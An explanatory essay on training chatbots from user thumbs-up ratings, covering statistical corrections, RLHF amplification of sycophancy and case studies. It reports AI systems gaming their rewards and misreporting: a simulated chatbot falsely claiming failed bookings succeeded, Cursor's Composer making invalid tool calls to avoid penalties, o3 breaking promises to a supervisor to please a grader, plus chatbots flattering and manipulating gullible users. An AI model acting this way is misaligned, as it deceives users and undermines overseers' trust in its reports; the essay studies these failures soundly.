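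Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied this method to film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), since people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like. They started with a complete set of ratings, hid about 95% of them in a realistic, uneven pattern, and used the rest to judge several sets of predictions. One set was wrong by 0.102 stars on average and another by 0.026. Without weights, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. With weights, the estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

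Even when the method works, very uneven response rates give a few ratings enormous weights, so one stray click from a group that rarely responds can noticeably change the result.

Weighting also requires the right probability that each rating is observed. Schnabel and colleagues knew these probabilities in this test because they chose how to hide the ratings. A chatbot developer has to estimate them from observable features such as the topic and length of a conversation. If programmers rate more often than people who are chatting casually, weighting can correct for that. But this works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to respond.

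In the example, the developer sees only that 190 of 100,000 people rated A. If it gives each rating the same weight of about 526, approval stays at 37%. To weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings correctly, it would need to know what share of satisfied users responded. That requires knowing how many users were satisfied, which is what it wanted to find out.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows how little the ratings establish without further assumptions. If the silent users could all have disliked the answer or all have liked it, as in the dropout example, A's true approval could be anywhere from 0.07% to 99.88%. The width of this range equals the share of users who didn't respond, so it would shrink to 50 points if half responded. This is a strong argument for pressing people to answer, provided they answer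 honestly.

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming a mathematical form for how people's opinions affect whether they respond. *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods and a remedy* (2025) reports that a common version of this approach was very unreliable in simulations unless the researchers also made an assumption about the missing opinions.

Chen and colleagues instead have a language model read each conversation and judge, for example, how satisfied the customer seemed. Suppose the model applies the label "satisfied" to 90% of conversations where the customer gave a satisfied rating and 20% of those where the customer gave a dissatisfied one. If it applies that label to 69% of the conversations without a rating, then about 70% of the customers who left no rating were satisfied, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but among customers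 with the same true opinion, it must make the same mistakes equally often for those who leave a rating and those who don't. With more than two grades, the method may give only a range. In tests based on real customer-service conversations, these ranges were about 89% narrower than those calculated without the model's judgements.

The assumption could fail if users who write furious messages are also the most likely to click thumbs-down. The language model would detect their dissatisfaction more easily than that of people who quietly gave up. The method also relies on the existing ratings to learn how satisfied and dissatisfied users write, so ratings given out of politeness would distort the results.

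*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts response probabilities to signals such as copying an answer. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but many users like an answer without copying it. The paper therefore trains one model to estimate whether a user liked an answer and another to estimate whether a satisfied user would give such a signal. If 70% of users like an answer and 20% of those copy it, 14% of all users copy it. About two thirds of the users who don't copy it also liked it, and training takes this into account.

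In tests with simulated copying on three datasets, this method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in true preferences. Treating every uncopied answer as a bad one explained 12%, 15% and 55%. Plain weighting did about as well overall, explaining 6%, 15% and 59%.

The method is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and data on copying alone isn't enough to determine them. If 14% of users copy an answer, it could be that 35% liked it and 40% of those copied it, or that 40% liked it and 35% of those copied it. The models can separate the rate of liking from the rate of copying among those who liked the answer only through their assumptions about how each depends on the content.

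### How training magnifies a small bias

Once a reward model has learned to rank answers in the wrong order, training makes the chatbot produce more of the answers with inflated scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. In the idealised form of RLHF it studies, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A standard penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot limits β.

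Suppose the chatbot starts out giving blunt and warm answers equally often, and the developer scores each by the log-odds of its observed approval. Careless ratings reduce A's true lead from 0.44 to 0.32, while polite ratings turn it into a lead of 0.23 for B. The share of warm answers after training is then:

| Strength of training (β) | Honest ratings | A third careless | Polite ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
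| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 76% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 91% |

Careless ratings slow the chatbot's improvement, but stronger training still moves it in the right direction. When users rate politely, a lead of 4.5 percentage points in approval for warm answers is enough to make nearly all the chatbot's answers warm.

The main theorem in Shapira and colleagues' analysis covers any behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. The change in how often it occurs is

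Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original chatbot's answers. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the behaviour is more common among answers with high scores. Training then increases it, even if nobody wanted that. If the original chatbot always or never shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero and this kind of training has nothing to amplify.

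Real training chooses among more than two answers, and it can find ones that benefit more from the bias than B does. Suppose only 50% of users like a flattering answer, but 60% of the rest approve it out of politeness. Its observed approval is 80%, higher than that of A or B. If the original chatbot produces such an answer once in 20 attempts, picking the best-scoring of four candidates (the number Meta used when it trained on hearts) will select one 19% of the time. This rises to 56% with 16 candidates and 96% with 64.

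Shapira and colleagues also trace the bias to the raters. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose 90% of them beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement. Strong training can still increase agreement, because its effect depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

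To see how common the problem is, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from a separate chatbot made its responses more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

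This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that pressure on raters caused the bias. Raters may have shared the user's mistake, or the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their more encouraging style, which the researchers did not control for. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users are more biased in this way than comparisons by independent raters.

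Better reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. On questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion, the models favoured agreement between 24% and 63% of the time once the user suggested a wrong answer. Removing one direction from a model's internal representation reduced some other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but it did not work for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

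Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the result of training as little as possible. In the example with A and B, a similar penalty of 0.23 on warm answers would cancel B's false lead and keep the share of warm answers at 50%. Honest ratings would have cut that share to 10% at a β of 5, so the penalty prevents a rise in warm answers but doesn't recover what users think. It also needs a reliable way to detect unwanted agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

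### Training that allows for wrong labels

Noise-robust training methods try to recover the true preferences from labels that are partly wrong. For careless approval, the developer can simply run the formula backwards:

p = (observed approval − λq) / (1 − λ)

With the correct λ and q, A's 73% becomes 70% again and B's 67% becomes 60%. Chowdhury and colleagues do something similar for comparisons. They calculate the training error for each label as given and for the same label reversed, then combine the two as

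[(1 − ε) × error as given − ε × error if reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the error that the correct labels would have produced.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. If a developer mistakes politeness for carelessness and applies the first formula to the polite ratings, A's 71.5% becomes 67% and B's 76% becomes 74%. B's false lead grows from 4.5 points to 6.7, since this kind of correction can widen the gap between two answers but can't reverse their order.

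Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the developer knows ε, and suggest choosing it in practice by testing different values on data held back from training. If the same polite raters labelled those data, the test will favour the value that best predicts their polite answers.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate each label's chance of being wrong from the length of the two answers, how predictable the text is and how far apart the scores are. Training can then reverse labels estimated to be more likely wrong than right. In one test, they reversed 40% of the labels in a pattern that depended on such features. A small model then picked the better answer 52% of the time when trained with ordinary DPO, 48% with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction and 71% with the new method, which reached 73% without the added errors.

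The recovery is impressive, but the errors followed the kind of pattern the method is designed to detect. Its guarantee requires an accurate model of when people give wrong labels. Politeness may depend on an answer's warmth, which is not among the listed features. Adding a measure of warmth would not be enough, because the method would still have to separate polite approval of warm answers from real approval. The method also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but politeness turns disapproval into approval and rarely the reverse.

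A more cautious approach is to limit the damage without knowing the pattern. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses up to K labels. Their simplest defence discards the K comparisons that could do the most harm if reversed, whether or not they were. For a simplified class of models, they prove a limit on how far the result of training can then be from the result with correct labels.

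This guarantee would also cover politeness, as long as politeness changed no more than K labels. But K could be large, since politeness changes 16 of every 100 ratings of B in the example, and the developer would have to know how many labels had changed or overestimate the number. The method also discards the comparisons in which the two answers differ most. If those include the comparisons between blunt and warm answers, the chatbot may avoid learning the wrong preference but also fail to learn the right one.

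## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on real users' approval and published accounts of the results. Rating answers was optional for their users, and most of the other evidence comes from simulations, so none of these cases directly tests forced feedback. They do show which kinds of answers this training encourages, even when users give approval voluntarily.

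### Goodbyes that earned hearts

After Meta trained its chatbot on hearts from users, the chatbot said goodbye more often. Han and colleagues found the word "bye" in 0.72% of answers from the version trained without hearts, 2.0% from the version that gave them a small weight and 2.8% from the version that gave them three times that weight. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Even the version with the small weight answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

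Users often gave a heart to say goodbye, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one in the training data. Such a heart probably expresses thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model counts it as approval of the final message, an error that can occur even when every user is honest.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts, however. If messages with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points adds only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which fits the same tendency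 to end conversations.

The training lowered the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety, though users may well prefer a cheerful chatbot. The separate reward model for helpfulness scored the original version at 1.53, the lightly trained version at 1.46 and the heavily trained version at 1.28. Han and colleagues describe these as falls of 4% and 16%, but only the gap between Bradley–Terry scores matters. Given these gaps, paid annotators would be expected to choose the original version's answer over the heavily trained version's about 56% of the time, and over the lightly trained version's about 52% of the time. Some of the loss may have come from giving helpfulness a smaller share of the training, rather than from any harm done by training on hearts. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the rate of violations rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both trained versions.

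The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show how accurate the predictions would be once a chatbot was trained to raise its score. The model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

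The lightly trained version's 9.7% rise in hearts is an uncertain estimate, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the heavily trained version. Han and colleagues still preferred the lighter version, which gained hearts with little loss of helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes. They suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

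### Why another Meta team avoided direct training on thumbs

The Meta team behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was more cautious. Nie and colleagues found four biases in the reactions of their users:

| What the team observed | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and react to the final answer | Long answers are better than questions |
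| Users tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common | Flattery is good |
| The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images | Some kinds of conversation are better than others |
| Satisfaction with earlier messages affects the rating of the latest one | The mood so far matters more than the latest answer |

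Some of these biases are more dangerous than others. High ratings for romantic role-play raise the scores of all candidate answers to a romantic message, so they hardly affect which answer scores highest. A preference for flattery does affect this, because some candidates flatter the user more than others.

The team concluded that predicted thumbs ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward, since a chatbot could too easily learn to exploit these biases. It also cited the failure of the twelfth version of its model. One reward model, tested on users' conversations, scored that version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Another, tested on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, depth of engagement, which measures how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a rate above 65% as a warning that training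 has gone too far.

Those reward models seem to have learned from annotators' comparisons rather than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The failure is therefore evidence against training too hard on any imperfect prediction of what people like. The team also kept trying to please users, since it still judged each new version by how much people used it.

Training can also make a habit more common when ratings don't reward it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so emojis could not raise an answer's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A chatbot that becomes warmer during training may therefore not have learned this from approval.

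### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

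The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. They had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

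This falls short of saying that thumbs ratings caused the problem. Meta's live test compared versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, but OpenAI's account gives no such comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as already part of how the company taught its models. The April change may therefore have been in how the ratings entered training, or how much they counted.

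OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if it has learned to flatter. The test could therefore show that users approved of the new version, but not whether their approval was a good guide to its quality.

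Other checks missed the problem too. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mainly about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

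The users in the test may have been sincere. People can like an answer at the time and still be worse off for it, in which case even an accurate record of their private views would mislead a developer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in optional ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. These conversations had a higher rate of thumbs-up than average.

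The topic may explain part of this difference. Flagged conversations were most common in areas such as relationships and health, and Nie and colleagues had found that the balance of ratings varies with the kind of conversation. Severe cases were also rare. The most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. But Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, so the problem is not limited to user ratings.

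Asking people again later would catch only some of these cases. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude they regretted sending it. But most users who had acted on a false belief Claude had endorsed still held that belief, and would presumably have given the same thumbs-up a week later.

Restoring the old GPT-4o did not end flattery by chatbots. *Sycophantic Praise*, a study from June 2026, measured excessive praise in several newer models and found it in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning, 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On economics questions, the figure for Claude was only 1.3%. Most of the praise was for the user's answer or conclusion rather than for the user as a person. The study compared finished models, not ways of training them, so its results do not show where the habit came from.

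### Learning which users to flatter

A chatbot can also treat a few users very badly without this showing in its average approval rate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama chatbot on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models, and chose situations in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating. In one, a chef who had given up heroin asked about taking "just a small hit" before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

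At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, and the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot could read notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to give harmful answers to the susceptible users while behaving well with the rest. When a man described as independent asked for help with his temper, it suggested exploring the causes. When the notes described the same man as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and advised him to assert his dominance.

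Selective flattery pays even when very few users respond to it. Suppose that susceptible users approve of flattery 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while the other 98% of users approve of flattery 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time:

| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Flatters everyone | 11.6% |
| Flatters only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

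A developer who watched the overall rate would see a small improvement. In the simulation, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users from the original, probably because the test questions contained none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The usual remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

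The simulation does not show how common such users are. The researchers decided in advance how susceptible users would react, and the notes made these users fairly easy to recognise. In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, the chatbot could also learn from subtler clues, though sometimes with more difficulty. Williams and colleagues did not test real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite Wen and co-authors (2024), who found similar effects with human annotators in less serious situations.

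Paid raters offer some protection against this kind of targeting because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't pick out the most gullible. A chatbot that stores information about its users and is trained on their ratings may be able to identify the gullible ones, and its training rewards tricks that win their approval.

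### When the chatbot creates the pressure

So far in this section, the chatbot has exploited feedback that users gave freely, but it could also learn to put pressure on them. In the earlier model of politeness, an answer's observed approval is p + s(1 − p), where p is the share of users who privately approve and s is the share of the others who approve anyway. Training can raise this number by making answers better, which increases p, or by making criticism feel unkind, which increases s, and users' clicks look the same in both cases.

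If p is 60% and s is 5%, a one-point rise in p adds 0.95 points to observed approval, and a one-point rise in s adds 0.40. If p is 30%, a one-point rise in s adds 0.70. Discouraging criticism therefore raises observed approval most when the answers are worst. A chatbot might discourage criticism by stressing how hard it has tried, apologising at length or sounding hurt.

Some chatbots already put emotional pressure on users, though in a different setting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps by saying goodbye after a short conversation. In 37% of their replies, five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, never did this.

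The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion based on GPT-4 and say goodbye. To some, the chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" These people sent an average of 0.93 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. Of the coded replies from this group, 54% were polite and 21% pushed back. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

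The experiment counted messages, so it's unclear whether such courtesy would extend to ratings. Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests it might not, because needy or coercive farewells made people more likely to feel manipulated, want to leave the app and speak badly of it. Obvious guilt-tripping could therefore lower approval of a chatbot, while a gentler appeal might raise it. A company that rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations would have more reason to worry, because people sent an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective farewell, which hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say.

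The researchers also did not examine how the apps came to behave this way. The companies may have designed the behaviour, or the chatbots may have copied it from fiction and conversations in their training data. None of these studies shows a chatbot learning from ratings to make criticism feel unkind, so this part of the argument remains a prediction.

There is better evidence that chatbots learn to avoid situations where they would get a bad rating. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking system failed. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check immediately, or to talk them out of booking.

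The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to avoid disapproval by discouraging bookings instead, which was harder to detect. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the chatbot suggested trying a shorter film first and did not mention the error.

*Real time RL for Composer* describes a similar problem in a real product. Cursor trained Composer, its AI model for programmers, on signals from live use. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the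 user clarifying questions, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

Meta's thumbs ratings discouraged clarifying questions because users rarely rewarded them, whereas Cursor's signal encouraged them because asking was a safe way to avoid a penalty. Neither signal measured whether a question was worth asking.

In the booking simulation and in Cursor's product, the AI's own behavior caused a selection error. Failures that would have drawn a bad rating dropped out of the data, so the average reward could rise without the work improving. This can happen whether ratings are voluntary or compulsory, because users can't give a bad rating to a booking that the chatbot talked them out of making.

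### Siding with the grader

The examples above involve particular tricks, such as saying goodbye or breaking a tool call. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what earns a reward and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used versions saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

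The researchers gave these versions false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

| Share of cases in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
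|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whose preferences the model followed when the grader and users wanted different things. In some documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, or the reverse. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders instead, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. The trend against users was therefore specific to the grader and not a general change in how the model responded to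 authority. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

The method may be less reliable for users than for graders. To check it, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders or users, then tried to tell them apart. On three of the four tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think it had not learned its role well, which is plausible because it did lean more towards users than the original model did.

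The grader in these experiments was a program that scored code, so the results don't directly show what happens with thumbs ratings. When a chatbot learns from thumbs ratings, the user is also the grader, but the two roles can still conflict because users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms them, as some of Claude's users apparently did. A model with a general habit of following the grader would then pursue the thumbs-up despite the harm. The same habit can also support good behaviour, since the late version of o3 nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty earned the reward.

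## How to collect approval that can be trusted

To find out how much approval comes from pressure, a developer can change the rating prompt for some users and not for others.

### Varying the pressure at random

Suppose most users see a rating prompt that they can easily skip, and their ratings are linked to their accounts. Small random groups instead see a prompt that they can't skip, one that unlocks more messages when answered, or one with a promise of confidentiality. Each variant changes only one thing about the ordinary prompt, so any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from that change.

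A change in approval doesn't reveal its own cause. The developer can narrow it down by recording how long users take to rate, asking some of them again in private a day later, and checking how well ratings predict outcomes such as whether a program ran. The likely effects of pressure should leave different traces:

| Effect of pressure | Approval | Time taken | Agreement with a later private rating | Link with outcomes |
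|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users click without reading | Usually rises | Falls | Falls | Weakens |
| Dissatisfied users are polite | Rises, most for warm answers | Changes little | Falls for thumbs-up only | Weakens |
| Silent users start to answer honestly | Moves either way | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |

A compulsory prompt may have all three effects at once. To measure reporting error separately, the developer can wait until users have pressed "rate" and then promise confidentiality to a random half of them. Everyone in both halves was willing to rate, so a difference between the two halves' ratings mostly reflects what users choose to report.

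Answers also have to appear on screen in the same way for every group. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged the same answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually.

Such tests should be short and use small groups, because a prompt that blocks the next message is still forced action.

### Estimating how many users approve only under pressure

In the earlier model of politeness, s was the share of dissatisfied users who approve anyway. An experiment can estimate it:

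s = (approval under pressure − private approval) / (1 − private approval)

Suppose 760 of 1,000 randomly chosen users approve of a warm answer when they rate it under pressure, and 600 of another 1,000 approve when they rate it confidentially. Then s is 0.16/0.40, or 40%. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which gives a range of about 32% to 48%.

Economists use the same calculation to measure persuasion. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act when they receive a message, among those who would not act without it. The formula gives a single number only if the message never stops anyone who would otherwise have acted. Rating prompts may break this condition, because a user who likes an answer might click thumbs-down out of resentment. At the extreme, all 400 dissatisfied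 users would approve under pressure and 240 of the 600 satisfied ones would disapprove, which also gives 760 approvals. Without the condition, s could be anything from 40% to 100%.

Missing responses add more uncertainty. If only 850 of the 1,000 people in the confidential group respond, and 510 of them approve, approval among respondents is still 60%. But the other 150 could all have liked the answer or all have disliked it. Even if pressure never stops people who like the answer from approving it, s could be anywhere from 29% to 51%.

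The developer should repeat the estimate for each kind of answer, because politeness can reverse their ranking only if s differs between them. However, the estimate doesn't show which ratings are false. In the example, about 160 of the 760 thumbs-up come from people who privately disapprove, and their clicks look like everyone else's.

### What records of behaviour cannot reveal

*From Observation to Intervention* explains why more data from pressured users would not have produced this estimate. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes work and sometimes fail, and an observer sees only the choices. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that works with probability μ then seems to work with probability

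ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If an option works 60% of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, the option will seem to work 76% of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does work that often. In simulations, statistical classifiers given thousands of records of such behavior told the two kinds of user apart no better than chance.

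Unlike politeness, which affects what people say, this bias affects what they perceive. But the arithmetic is the same as in the model of politeness, with v in place of s, and ratings alone again can't separate the two users. An observer who also saw whether the options had worked could separate them, which is a good reason to collect outcomes as well as ratings.

An observer can reveal some biases by intervening. Someone with confirmation bias discounts bad results from an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulation, the two groups' choices had almost completely separated after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the user's choices, and after 27 when it did not.

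The same test can fail to detect a different bias. Users who overlook some successes but never mistake a failure for a success react to a run of failures just as unbiased users do. Developers therefore have to choose a test that suits the bias they suspect.

These results come from simulated users, and the paper warns that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real ones. It calls for a strict ban on made-up outcomes and for low-stakes tests with consenting people. Changing whether users can skip a prompt is much milder, since every user still gets a genuine answer.

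### Design choices and their costs

In its guidance on AI products, Microsoft recommends a permanent feedback button that lets users rate each output separately. The system can also ask for feedback when a company needs it on a particular feature or from a particular group. Microsoft advises asking only occasionally and deciding whether to ask everyone or groups in rotation. It warns against badly timed interruptions and biased samples, and notes that people with moderate views may stay silent. If ratings are biased in this way, it recommends adding other data.

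A developer that asks a random sample of users for ratings knows who didn't respond and can ask some of them again. Suppose it asks 10,000 users once and 2,000 respond, of whom 75% approve. It then offers 400 of the nonrespondents, chosen at random, a small payment for any rating, good or bad. If nearly all accept and 55% of them approve, overall approval is about 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 55%, or 59%. The payment puts a little pressure on users, but it corrects a selection error of about 16 percentage points. The drawbacks are the expense, some careless clicks, and far fewer ratings than a prompt after every answer would collect.

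In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied how to make rating easier. They inspected 40 products with AI features, eight of which had no feedback tool for those features. They also had 24 eBay employees assess some of the tools and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

Some existing forms had compulsory parts, such as a written comment or a list of problems that might not include the user's own. The researchers recommend making everything after the thumbs-up or thumbs-down optional and the form easy to leave, because people who think they must explain a rating may not give one. One tester worried that the word "optional" lets users "off the hook", and making questions easy to skip does have that drawback. The researchers also suggest letting users withdraw a rating for five to ten seconds after sending it.

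Many products asked for details only after negative feedback. This makes criticism more work than praise and could push users in a hurry towards a thumbs-up. Asking for optional details after both ratings, or after neither, would make the two equally easy. Testers also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest output or to the whole feature, so a sincere rating can be applied to the wrong one. Most testers preferred a label that named the feature.

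The study shows which forms people found clear and pleasant but did not test whether those forms produce more accurate ratings. eBay funded the work and employed two of the four researchers, although the other two ran the user tests.

A neutral option is easy to add, but it gives users who want to save effort another way to avoid making a judgment. "No difference" and "can't tell yet" should be separate choices, because a user who can't tell yet may have a useful opinion later.

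Confidentiality involves a bigger trade-off. If users fill in a form on a separate page without giving their names, they needn't fear exposure or feel they should be polite to the chatbot. But the developer may not know which answer a rating refers to, and without knowing that, can't investigate a fault or train on the answer. Most of the eBay testers had little interest in anonymity. Some wanted the company to be able to contact them, and a few doubted that a switch to hide their identity would work. However, they were imagining problems with shopping tools, and an employee who criticises a chatbot the boss has chosen has more to lose.

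Collecting approval only once users can judge the result reduces a different error. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers who relied on a chatbot to choose among three products. When the chatbot was trained to earn high ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose, but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

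The researchers then showed the shoppers, who were simulated by a language model, how a purchase would turn out before asking for a rating. A chatbot trained on these ratings said that no option had 8K, and both the value of purchases and satisfaction rose. In a separate online study with people, this kind of training also improved both choices and satisfaction.

Fewer real users respond after a delay, as happened on the travel site, and their memories fade. The right delay also depends on the task. A programmer may know within a minute whether an answer worked, while someone who asked for career advice may not know for a year.

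### Hiding individual answers behind chance

Some ratings remain risky however carefully the developer asks. Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, lets people answer without revealing their own view. A private spinner selects one of two opposite statements, such as "The assistant wastes my time" and "The assistant does not waste my time". The respondent says only whether the selected statement is true. If the spinner selects the critical statement with probability p, and a share π of staff agree with it, then

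P(yes) = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The employer knows p and can work out the share of critics:

π = [P(yes) − (1 − p)] / (2p − 1)

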